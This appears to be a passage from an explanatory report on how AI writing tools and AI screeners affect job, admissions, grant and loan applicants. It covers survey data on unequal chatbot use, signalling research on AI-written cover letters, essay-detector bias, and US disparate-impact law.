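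Baumann and colleagues argue that a shared bias among AI reviewers is worse than the biases of individual people. Human reviewers have different biases, which partly cancel out when several of them read a paper. In their experiment, two AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49, while AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15. A rewrite that raises one model's score will therefore tend to raise the others', and an author who writes plainly may get lower scores from all of them.

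Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time, but the higher average AI score only 71% of the time. Some of that difference may be because a typical paper had more human reviews than AI reviews, which makes the human average less noisy.

If everyone rewrites, authors may gain little and reviewers may lose information. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten papers were about 6.5% more alike than the originals on a standard measure of similarity. Similarly, the grant abstracts with more AI use were closer to recently funded work. A funder that wants unusual ideas has reason to worry about this even if every applicant has the same tools.

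### Loan applications

The idea that AI screeners in lending prefer polished writing is inferred from other fields. Polish can have little effect when a lender decides on income, debts and repayment history. It could matter where borrowers have to explain themselves, as in a small firm's business plan or a microloan applicant's description of what the money is for. If a language model scores that text, the results for résumés and papers are a reason to test the model for a preference for polish.

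Any such preference would probably be smaller when the model also sees the borrower's finances, much as adding a CV shrank the best writing tool's advantage in Pagan and colleagues' study. If Nell left the depot and applied for a loan to buy her own van, two years of accounts should count for more than her description of her plans. A first-time borrower with no accounts would depend more on the description.

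Lenders can check whether polish deserves any weight more easily than universities can, because they find out fairly directly which borrowers repay. But they find this out only for the people they lend to, so they could not tell from repayment records alone which good borrowers a screener had turned away for writing plainly.

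## Who lacks AI writing tools, and who loses by it

Nell has no AI writing tool, but applicants can also fall behind because they have only a free tool, use a good one badly, or use one competently but meet a reader who dislikes the result. These problems affect different groups. Richer and younger Americans are more likely to use AI chatbots, so having no tool is mostly a problem for older and poorer people. At one selective university, however, poorer applicants appear to have relied on AI more heavily than richer ones, and heavier use was associated with worse results.

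### People who use no AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

| Group | Share who ever use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| All adults | 49% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
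| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 47% |
| White | 46% |
| Hispanic | 49% |
| Black | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% |

The income gap in chatbot use is 25 points, and the gap between the youngest adults and those aged 50 to 64, many of whom still apply for jobs, is almost as large. Black and Hispanic adults use chatbots about as much as white adults do. Men led women by 11 points in 2024, and that gap has nearly closed, but men are still more likely to use a chatbot daily (27% versus 20%).

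Older people seem to be catching up. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 37% of people aged 50 to 64 now use ChatGPT, up from 25% in 2025. That is close to the 41% of people aged 30 to 49 who used it in 2025.

Pew's table has no rows for education, disability or first language. On education, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 57% of Americans, and 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. Disability and first language matter because people with dyslexia or those writing in a second language probably gain more from an AI rewrite than most people do, and so lose more without a tool. Pew's 70% for Asian adults can't be applied to second-language writers in general, since it leaves out people who do not speak English.

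SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports that 65% of adults in May 2026 had used an AI platform in the past week, which is higher than Pew's figure for people who use a chatbot at all. The two surveys used different questions, and neither measures the share of people who use AI to polish job applications. In Employ's poll, that share was only about 13%.

A large gap in tool use can produce a small gap in group results. The invented screener passes 30% of plain applications and 40% of polished ones. If every chatbot user polishes and nobody else does, Pew's figures imply that it would pass 36.6% of upper-income applicants and 34.1% of lower-income ones. The 25-point gap in use becomes a 2.5-point gap in results, because many lower-income people use chatbots and many upper-income people don't. Nell's chance of passing is still ten points lower than if she had polished her application. Whether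 a 2.5-point group difference matters legally is a separate question.

Most people without a tool do not seem to want one. Pew asked non-users about five reasons for not using chatbots, and 60% called lack of interest a major one. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said not knowing how to use one was a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The five reasons did not include cost, so the survey cannot show how many people go without a tool because of the price.

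Some people avoid chatbots for privacy reasons and would not use a free one either, which weakens the case for free subscriptions as a remedy. Their choice does less to justify a screener that favours polished applications. Not wanting to give a chatbot their employment history is reasonable, and it has no bearing on whether they can do a job such as planning van routes.

### Free tools and paid ones

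The best-known evidence that paying helps comes from experiments in which Cohen and colleagues had eight models from 2024 improve technology-sector résumés, using a general instruction that did not mention a particular job. They then scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that is not a language model and compares the words in a résumé with those in a job advert.

They conclude that newer, premium models raised scores more than cheaper or free ones, which had little effect. The prices they list only partly fit this pattern. The middle column below is based on a rewrite that takes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in and 1,000 out, at the paper's prices for access through a developer interface.

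| Model | Cost of one rewrite, in US cents | Effect on résumé scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | Clear gain |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Clear gain |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | Clear gain |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.18 | Fairly good for its price |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.18 | Fairly good for its price |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.12 | No significant average gain |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08 | No significant average gain |
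| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | Close to GPT-4o in a simulation |

The two most expensive models worked and two of the cheapest did not, but the cheapest of all did nearly as well as GPT-4o. Gains also varied from person to person. GPT-4o raised the scores of 75% of the 520 résumés tested, while Mixtral raised about half, the share expected from random changes.

At the developer price, each rewrite cost less than one cent, and $20 would have bought about 3,200 GPT-4o rewrites. Most people would instead have bought ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month at the time. People went without the better models because of the subscription price or because they didn't know those models were better.

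The GPT-4o-mini result comes from a hiring simulation in which Cohen and colleagues gave half of the applicants GPT-4o and varied what the other half had. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the two halves in the share of qualified applicants who passed an ordinary screen.

| Tool available to the other half | Product manager job | UX designer job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 15 |
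| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 0 |

When the other half had no tool, only 11% of all qualified applicants passed for the first job and 22% for the second, so gaps of 10 and 27 points are very large. But GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's free model until it released GPT-4o-mini, and that change removed more than half of the gap for one job and all of it for the other.

The simulation probably overstates how much applicants lose by not having a tool. In it, applicants with a tool submit whichever version scores higher, the original or the rewrite, but real applicants never see the score. The simulated applicants therefore get two tries, and would gain something even from a tool that changed scores at random.

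Polishing an application well with AI has become much cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months (Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a five- to tenfold fall each year.

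The GPT-4o version in the experiment dates from August 2024. If the cost of AI writing followed the same trend, polishing text to that standard would cost about one four-hundredth as much by December 2026, or about one fortieth if costs fell fivefold each year. At either rate, the cost of computing would no longer explain why anyone lacks AI writing tools.

Roodman measured mathematics, science and games, though, not prose. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also points out that the estimate is for the cost of reaching a set level of performance, not the average price of AI. A subscription can stay at the same price while the model behind it improves. Applicants can also run a model at home. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading ones by a year or less, but an applicant with only a phone cannot run them.

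The 2024 finding probably no longer holds for basic polish. In Pagan and colleagues' tests of mostly newer screeners, the choice of writing tool made little difference once the screener also saw the CV. Paying may still help people who apply for many jobs, because a daily message limit could matter to someone who rewrites a CV for forty jobs, though it hardly matters to someone who polishes one. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies could again make their paid models much better than their free ones.

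Richer people use different tools. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. Half of US adults live in households earning at least $100,000, compared with 80% of Claude's users, 60% of ChatGPT's and 56% of Gemini's. Of the six main services, only Meta AI had users who were poorer than average, with 37% in that bracket. But many high earners did not use AI at all (44%, according to The Decoder).

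Some people get a paid AI tool through their job. Ipsos (2026) found that, of 373 people who had used AI for work, 33% used a service their employer provided and another 11% used both an employer's service and their own. People who lose their job also lose access to the employer's tool, just when they need to write applications. Those who are still employed may not want to use the company's account to apply for other jobs.

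An applicant with a weak AI writing tool may never find out if it hurt their chances. The Decoder mentions a study by Anthropic in which stronger models negotiated better prices and users of weaker models did not realise they were at a disadvantage. Job applicants get even less feedback, because a rejection seldom comes with a score.

### Using the same tool less well

Two people using the same tool can produce very different applications. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bassignana, Curry and Hovy (2025) that people of higher socioeconomic status give language models more abstract instructions, while those of lower status make more concrete requests. It also cites a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which better-off students made larger gains in their writing.

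Confidence in using chatbots also varies by age and gender. In Pew's survey, about three in ten adults under 30 were very or extremely confident, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 22% for men and 15% for women. Respondents rated their own confidence, which doesn't show whether they can use a chatbot to produce a good CV.

While preparing their experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a designer's résumé and an advert for a project manager, and asked it to tailor the résumé to the job, as an ambitious applicant would. The designer had listed drawing skills, games experience and project management software such as Trello and Jira. ChatGPT's version described a "self-motivated project manager" who had managed "the full project life cycle" and led cross-functional teams. It also left blanks for the applicant's name, employer and dates.

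A careful user would remove the invented career and fill in the blanks. Someone in a hurry, or with weak English, might miss the invented career, and a word-matching screener might even reward it. The researchers switched to a general instruction telling the model not to add facts. An applicant can do the same for free, but has to know about the problem first.

A tool may also write differently for different people. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, in which six models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The researchers chose each applicant's gender at random. Even after they removed direct references to gender, a program identified the applicant's gender from the wording 81% of the time.

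When models screened these résumés, the average gap between men and women was near zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Asking the models that wrote the résumés for gender-neutral writing left much of the bias in place, while more detail about education and experience reduced some of it. These models wrote whole résumés, so a tool that only edits an applicant's own sentences may introduce less of this bias.

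### Heavier use and lower odds at one university

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on who uses AI in real applications. They studied 81,663 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university from the 2019–20 through 2023–24 admissions cycles. They counted applicants with a fee waiver as having lower socioeconomic status. They estimated AI use from the text of each essay, since nobody had asked the applicants whether they used it.

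Like Qian and colleagues' method for grant abstracts, the detector relies on differences in word use between human and AI text. The human examples are essays that people submitted before applicants had much chance to use ChatGPT. For the AI examples, GPT-4o answered the same questions, posing as a high school student. The detector treats each new essay as a mixture:

Expected frequency of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human essays + α × its frequency in AI essays

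The detector then finds the value of α, between 0 and 1, that best fits the essay. A value of 0.10 means that the wording resembles a mix of 90% human and 10% AI text. When the researchers tested the detector on mixtures whose share of AI text they knew, its estimates were close, though slightly too high for purely human text.

That small error matters because the real values are small too. In the cycles before 2023–24, the average estimate was already around 0.03 to 0.05. In 2023–24 it reached 0.102 for applicants with a fee waiver and 0.080 for the others, so perhaps half of the lower figure is error. The difference between the groups is more reliable if the error is about the same for both.

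Applicants with and without a waiver were about equally likely to use AI at all. The detector found no AI in 40.5% of essays from applicants with a waiver and 39.5% of the rest. Heavy use, which the researchers define as an estimate above 0.13, was more common among applicants with a waiver (22.7%) than among the others (18.7%). Lee and colleagues suggest that AI takes the place of tutors and essay coaches whom poorer students cannot afford, which would explain their heavier use.

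Applicants with more AI in their essays had worse results. Lee and colleagues compared 17,654 applicants from 2023–24, adjusting for grades, test scores, sex, type of school, honours and whether the applicant's parents had been to college. They counted a place on the waitlist as a success. Their model links AI use to the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

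Odds compared with no AI = e^(−0.922α) without a waiver, or e^(−1.949α) with one

At the heavy-use threshold of 0.13, the odds are about 11% lower for applicants without a waiver and 22% lower for those with one. At 0.20, they are 17% lower for applicants without a waiver and about 33% lower for those with one.

The doubling looks smaller as a change in probability. In 2023–24, 26.3% of applicants without a waiver and 12.3% of those with one succeeded. The lower odds at 0.13 would reduce those rates to about 24.0% and 9.8%. Both groups would lose between two and three percentage points, but this is a larger share of the poorer group's chances because its success rate was lower to begin with.

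The difference between the groups is also uncertain. At the same threshold, the 95% interval for the extra penalty runs from about 2% to about 22% of the odds.

### Why this is only an association

Students who rely heavily on AI may differ from other students in ways that the university can see but the study didn't measure. Someone who starts the essay the night before the deadline may use more AI and also have less of a story to tell. The study adjusts for grades and test scores, but not for recommendation letters or the substance of the essay. Lee and colleagues say their data cannot show that AI use caused the rejections. They propose testing this with an experiment in which researchers submit essays that are identical except for the amount of AI help.

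They also compared how the two groups' success rates changed over time. Before 2023–24, 23.6% of applicants without a waiver succeeded, compared with 12.9% of those with one, a gap of 10.7 points. In 2023–24 the gap was 14.0 points. Attributing the increase to ChatGPT requires assuming that both rates would otherwise have changed by the same number of points.

The gap between applicants with and without a waiver was already changing before ChatGPT. Applicants with a waiver did unusually well in the 2022 cycle, when many colleges had made admission tests optional because of the pandemic, and then fell back in 2023. That drop accounts for the whole increase in the gap. ChatGPT came out a month before the main deadline of the 2023 cycle, too late for most applicants to have used it. Between the 2023 and 2024 cycles, when AI use took off, the adjusted gap did not change. When the researchers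 left out the 2021 and 2022 cycles, the effect disappeared.

The paper's main text presents AI use as a partial explanation for the wider gap, but the checks in its appendix are strong evidence against that. The link between heavy AI use and rejection within 2023–24 still holds, because it does not depend on trends.

Lee and colleagues did not test an AI screener, and their explanations concern human readers. They also trained their detector on essays that GPT-4o had written from scratch, so it might barely pick up AI use by a student who wrote an essay and had a tool tidy it, as Paula did with her CV. The study is therefore better evidence about handing the writing over to AI than about polishing with it.

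### Readers who suspect AI

An essay that sounds like AI may score higher with an AI screener but lower with a human reader. Lee and colleagues think human readers' suspicion of such essays could explain part of the larger penalty for poorer students. They cite earlier research in which admissions staff distrusted highly polished essays, particularly when the polish did not match the rest of the application. A reader might accept a fluent essay from a well-funded private school but suspect that the same essay from a struggling school was bought.

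The style of AI essays would add to the mismatch. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* reports a comparison of more than 150,000 human essays with over 25,000 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The AI essays most resembled essays by male applicants from privileged backgrounds, and were closer to essays from private schools than from public schools. Newer models may write differently.

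Measured differences in style explain little of the extra penalty, however. Among applicants with detectable AI use, those with a waiver wrote essays that were about 3% shorter and slightly more repetitive. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for eleven such features, the extra penalty shrank by only 7%. Readers may have reacted to something these features don't measure, such as a lack of personal detail, or the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

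People who have not used AI also come under suspicion. Lee and colleagues' own detector flagged some AI use in essays written before ChatGPT, and they warn that its estimates cannot identify individual users. A university that treated a score of 0.13 as proof of AI use would accuse some honest applicants.

People writing in a second language face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged, because they tend to use common words and familiar phrases, and many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. They flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT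 had enriched the vocabulary, so second-language writers at that time could reduce the risk of a false accusation by using AI. Detectors have changed since 2023.

Many job applications go through a screener before a recruiter reads them. Paula's polished application may pass the screener but irritate the recruiter. Nell's "sorted things out when drops were late" might appeal to a recruiter who has read fifty CVs from "results-driven professionals", but only if her application passes the screener.

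## What polished writing says about an applicant

An employer that tells its screener to ignore polish may be discarding useful evidence. Before ChatGPT, a careful application took time and some skill, so a reader could infer more about the applicant than the facts it stated. This was true of letters tailored to the job on Freelancer.com, but much less so after language models spread. Clear English and a professional tone seem to have mattered little to employers there even before then.

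### Why effort can be evidence

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* in 1973. A signal is something an applicant does that lets the reader judge their ability, because weaker applicants find it harder to do. If a careful letter took everyone the same effort, even a great deal of it, strong and weak applicants would have the same reason to write one, and the reader would learn nothing from it.

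Suppose 100 people apply for 50 interviews, and half of them would be good at the job. An interview is worth $100 to each applicant. Writing a careful letter takes a strong applicant time and trouble worth $30. For a weak applicant the figure is $120, because someone who knows less about the work has to find out what to write. The interview is worth the effort only for the strong applicants, so they all write careful letters and the weak ones don't. The employer interviews the 50 people who sent careful letters, and all of them are strong.

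Now a tool cuts the cost of writing a careful letter to $1 for everyone. All 100 applicants send one, so the employer has to pick 50 people to interview at random, and only about 25 of them are strong.

If only half the applicants have the tool, and strong and weak applicants are equally likely to have it, the result depends on how the employer ranks the tool's letters. If they look as good as a strong applicant's own, the employer receives 75 careful letters, 25 of them from weak applicants. It interviews 50 of those 75 applicants, and about 33 of the 50 are strong. If its screener ranks the tool's letters above any a person writes, every interview goes to someone with the tool.

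| Who has the tool | Strong applicants among the 50 interviewed | Chance of an interview for a strong applicant without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 100% |
| Half, and its letters match a strong applicant's own | About 33 | 67% |
| Half, and the screener prefers its letters to all others | 25 | 0% |
| Everyone | About 25 | Does not apply |

An employer that could tell which letters were written with AI should prefer the ones people wrote themselves, because only strong applicants would have made the effort. In this example, a screener that favours AI text favours the wrong letters.

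Nell does not quite fit the example, because she is good at the job and may still find writing hard. Spence's condition concerns ability at the specific job. If good transport coordinators find writing no easier than bad ones do, their letters were a poor signal even before AI tools.

### Tailored letters before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the theory on about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs were one-off tasks with budgets of $30 to $250 and drew 2.7 million applications. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short letter.

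The researchers had a language model grade letters on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the advert, understood the task and avoided stock phrases. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and a letter that nearly copied another by the same person got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT came out, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chance of being hired by as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. When Galdin and Silbert separated the two groups of questions, they found that employers valued tailoring but placed no detectable value on what the second group measured. That group includes skills and experience, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of polish, but it gives little support to the idea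 that these employers valued good prose.

Tailoring seems to have mattered because it reflected effort. On average, applicants took about a minute and a half from opening the advert to applying. Employers could not see how long anyone had taken, but when the same person took longer, the letter was usually better tailored. Among those hired, people who had taken longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

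By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in a letter was worth $14.85, a fall of 42%. Letters' scores varied more than before, but employers cared less about the differences. They had good reason, because a higher score no longer predicted a five-star result, though the time an applicant spent still did. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower, so employers could no longer use the score to judge effort.

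### A simulated market without written signals

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters. They built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market, then removed the letters and left everything else unchanged. In this simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These are relative changes, so a top worker with a 5% chance of getting a job would have about a 4% chance without letters.

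Without letters, price matters more. More able workers in these data tended to need slightly more money to take a job, so they found it harder to compete on price. Able workers with high costs are hit hardest, losing 24% of their hires. Employers can still see an applicant's reputation and country, but these explain only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

The totals change much less. The share of jobs that lead to a hire falls from 40.9% to 40.2%, and the average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers as a group are about 4% worse off. Employers are slightly better off, because lower pay more than makes up for weaker hires. In the simulation, employers therefore have little financial reason to worry about losing the signal, though many able workers do.

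These results rest on several assumptions:

- Effort costs abler workers less. This is Spence's condition, and the researchers build it into the model.
- Ability can be inferred from effort. The researchers had no separate test of it. They worked it out from the time each person spent on a letter and how much extra time improved the chance of being hired, with a correction for people who simply work more slowly.
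- Workers know their chances, and employers correctly judge what a letter implies about ability.
- Employers do not use the price to judge ability, and they choose without talking to applicants first, although the site lets them send messages.
- Writing costs nothing for anyone, so nobody lacks a tool.

How the researchers infer ability matters most for someone like Nell. A good coder who hates writing letters and spends 20 seconds on each would count as a weak one. The simulation can't show what happens to such people, who might do better in a market that ignored letters. It also removes the signal completely, whereas the real signal lost less than half its value, so the changes in hiring so far are probably smaller than the simulated 19% and 14%.

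### What happened to actual hiring

Cui and colleagues studied how employers on the same site responded when its AI letter tool launched in April 2023. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after. They measured tailoring by how closely the words in a letter matched those in the advert.

After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. A callback here means that an employer started a private chat with an applicant. The link may have weakened partly because the tool helped weaker writers most. For workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better tailored than average, access to the tool improved tailoring only about half as much as it did for the average worker.

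The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the site's tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters in the second group may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who still tailored every letter by hand probably got less for the effort because other applicants were using AI. People without AI tools can therefore lose out even when the reader has no preference for AI text.

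Despite this, Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, pay or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. These results fit the simulation, in which the overall hiring rate also hardly moves. Weaker workers can replace stronger ones without changing the number of hires, and Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability that would reveal this. However, the steady completion rate is evidence against a large fall in the quality of the people hired.

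The simulation differs more clearly from the real market on pay, which falls by 5% in the simulation. But real letters kept some of their value, and employers found a partial substitute in applicants' reputation on the site, which became 22% more strongly linked to callbacks. Five months may also be too short for pay to adjust.

Within a month, the employers who had recently hired someone on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, and the rest cut it by 29%. An AI screener would presumably not adjust until someone changed the model or its instructions.

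### When help with writing adds information

The strongest evidence that writing help can be harmless is a 2021 experiment in which van Inwegen and colleagues tested a correction tool with 480,948 newcomers to an online labour market. Among people with approved profiles, 3% of those without the tool found work within a month. The tool raised that rate by 8% (95% range 3% to 13%), or about a quarter of a percentage point.

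Employers who hired people who had the tool gave them an average rating of 8.84 out of 10, against 8.835 for the others. If good spelling had been a signal of ability, those employers should have been disappointed more often.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because only about one in 13 of the hires with the tool happened because of it. If those extra hires had been rated a full point lower, the average would have fallen by only 0.07, about the size of its standard error. The ratings are compatible with extra hires who were anywhere from nearly two points worse to two points better. Van Inwegen and colleagues write that they could probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or about half a point, but their detailed calculation only makes a difference of a full standard deviation (2.3 points) unlikely. Employers paid people with the tool 8.4% more per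 hour and were still satisfied, which supports the researchers' view, though the pay difference was only borderline significant.

The paper explains the result with a model that differs from Spence's. In this model, able applicants can prove their ability by writing a good résumé, which weak applicants cannot do however hard they try. The effort of writing varies from person to person but is unrelated to ability. When writing becomes easier, more able people can show what they can do, and employers are no less satisfied.

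Nell fits this model better than she fits Spence's, but its implications for her are mixed. When other able people get help improving their résumés, those who still have poor résumés are less able on average. Employers then expect less of all of them and pay them less, including the able ones.

The model also assumes that weak applicants can't produce a good résumé. That is reasonable for a tool that corrects spelling, but much less so for one that can invent achievements, such as a 30% cut in late deliveries. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected newer tools to "ruin" writing as a signal.

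Whether an AI tool hides ability or reveals it depends on who gains most from it. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright describe an application's quality as a sum:

Quality = effort + expertise + boost from the tool + noise

A boost that was the same for everyone would do no harm, because the reader could subtract it. The difficulty is that the boost varies and the reader can't see by how much. One applicant may have a better tool than another, or no tool at all. If these differences are unrelated to expertise, they add noise. If experts gain much more than other people, applications become easier to tell apart. In the model, the share of the variation in expertise that a reader can infer is:

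Share = (*E* + *C*)² ÷ [*E* × (*E* + *B* + 2*C* + *N*)]

*E*, *B* and *N* are the variances of expertise, the boost and the noise, and *C* is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive when experts gain more. In the researchers' example, *E* and *N* are 1. Without a tool, *B* and *C* are zero and the share is 50%. With a tool, *B* is 2, and the share falls to 25% if the boost is unrelated to expertise but rises to 67% if *C* is 1.

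This model and the interview example lead to different conclusions about giving everyone the tool. In the example, a letter is either good or not, so once everyone can send a good one, letters no longer help distinguish between applicants. In the model, an equal boost preserves the differences between applicants, and the harm comes from unequal access. Which conclusion holds presumably depends on whether a tool brings everyone up to the same standard or improves each application by a similar amount.

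The researchers also ran an experiment in 2023 in which 343 people wrote cover letters or start-up pitches. Each person wrote for a field they had worked in and for one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field.

According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. The average squared error, the simplest measure, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which was not statistically significant, so the loss was probably small. Readers put the average chance that a writer had real experience at 45% with or without ChatGPT, but with it they were less sure which writers had that experience. They were also willing to pay about $2 more for further evidence, such as a background check, than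 the $37 they would have paid without ChatGPT.

Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT improved experts' texts more than non-experts', and there is some evidence that readers judged these writers more accurately as a result. The researchers suggest that experts who struggle with English still know their field's terms, which helps them get better text from ChatGPT. Polished writing may therefore let readers see knowledge that these experts' English had obscured.

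### When ignoring polish loses information

When writing is part of the job, as it is for a press officer, a screener that ignores the wording may miss something relevant. But the employer would learn more from a short supervised exercise than from a letter written at home, because under supervision writing a clear paragraph is again harder for a poor writer than for a good one.

The same applies to any text from a supervised setting, whatever the job. If a university has a screener read essays that applicants wrote in an exam room, the wording is the applicants' own and may be some evidence of their ability. An instruction to ignore polish should therefore apply only to particular documents.

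An employer could also let everyone use the same AI tool in the exercise and judge how they use it. Cui and colleagues found that workers sent more than three quarters of the site's AI letters within a minute of generating them. When a worker spent about three minutes longer on the AI's draft than they usually did, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. People may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the increase. But the finding suggests that what a person does with an AI draft can still be informative.

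Polish can also make real facts easier to find, especially for a human reader, so an employer that removes polish for scoring should still show the recruiter the applicant's own version. Polish could help the screener too, since it might miss a skill described in a clumsy sentence. The employer can check by having the screener list the facts in the plain and polished versions. If the lists differ, the screener is finding facts in the clearer version that it would otherwise miss.

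Tailoring needs particular care because it often changes an application's content. An applicant who explains what makes a task difficult has shown some understanding of the work, and a screener should count that even if it ignores the prose. Galdin and Silbert think AI could even improve matching when applicants use it to give employers useful information, such as which kinds of job they want, instead of competing to look as impressive as possible.

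None of this applies to the difference between "did the rota for 12 vans" and "scheduled a fleet of 12 vans". This is not a writing job, nobody supervised the text, and the fact is equally easy to find in both versions. An employer that ignores the difference loses almost no information that would help it choose between Paula and Nell.

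## Disparate-impact law and applicants without AI tools

No US federal law protects job applicants for being poor or lacking a writing tool. To challenge a screener that prefers polished CVs, Nell would have to show that the preference disproportionately harms a group the law does protect, such as older people or people of one national origin. She might succeed if the preference were very strong, but with differences in AI use like those in recent surveys, a moderate preference would often produce a disparity too small to prove. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases, though private lawsuits and state laws remain options.

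### The test for employers

The disparate-impact test goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that the company had broken the law whether or not it intended to discriminate.

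Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Since that 1991 amendment, a case has run in four steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice.
2. The applicant shows that it causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
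3. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
4. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

*Griggs* is a helpful precedent for Nell because Duke Power had not caused the difference in schooling. An employer does not cause unequal access to AI tools either, but it chooses a screener that puts applicants without them at a disadvantage.

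At the first step, Nell could challenge the whole screener or only its preference for polish. Title VII lets a claimant treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, but a paired test can separate polish from the rest. Nell would probably prefer the narrower challenge. An employer may be able to show that its screener as a whole picks good transport coordinators, but it would find it much harder to show that applicants who write "scheduled" do better work than those who write "did the rota for".

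An employer cannot defend a screener by showing that later interviews evened out the selection rates between groups. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the exam bring a disparate-impact claim. A screener that rejects applicants before the interview is the same kind of barrier.

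### Finding a protected group

Title VII cases most often concern race and sex, which are weakly linked to AI use. In Pew's 2026 survey, Black, Hispanic and white adults used chatbots at similar rates, and so did men and women. English-speaking Asian adults used them much more than any other group, so white applicants could bring a race claim as easily as Black applicants could.

National origin is a more plausible basis for a claim, since a preference for fluent English could hurt people who write it as a second language. But those people also have the most to gain from an AI tool and may therefore use one more often, so a claimant would need data on the actual applicants.

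The largest gap in AI use that the law might recognise is by age, with people over 50 using chatbots much less than people under 30. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). The Act gives weaker protection than Title VII, partly because employers have an easier defence. They have to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot defeat that defence by pointing to a better alternative. Two federal appeals courts, which together cover six states in the Midwest and Southeast, have also held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring these claims under the Act.

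Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an applicant with dyslexia may not need statistics about a group, because the Act covers selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability. If a criterion does this, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary. An applicant can also ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as having a person read the application, but only someone who knows that a screener is in use would think to ask.

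### An invented case

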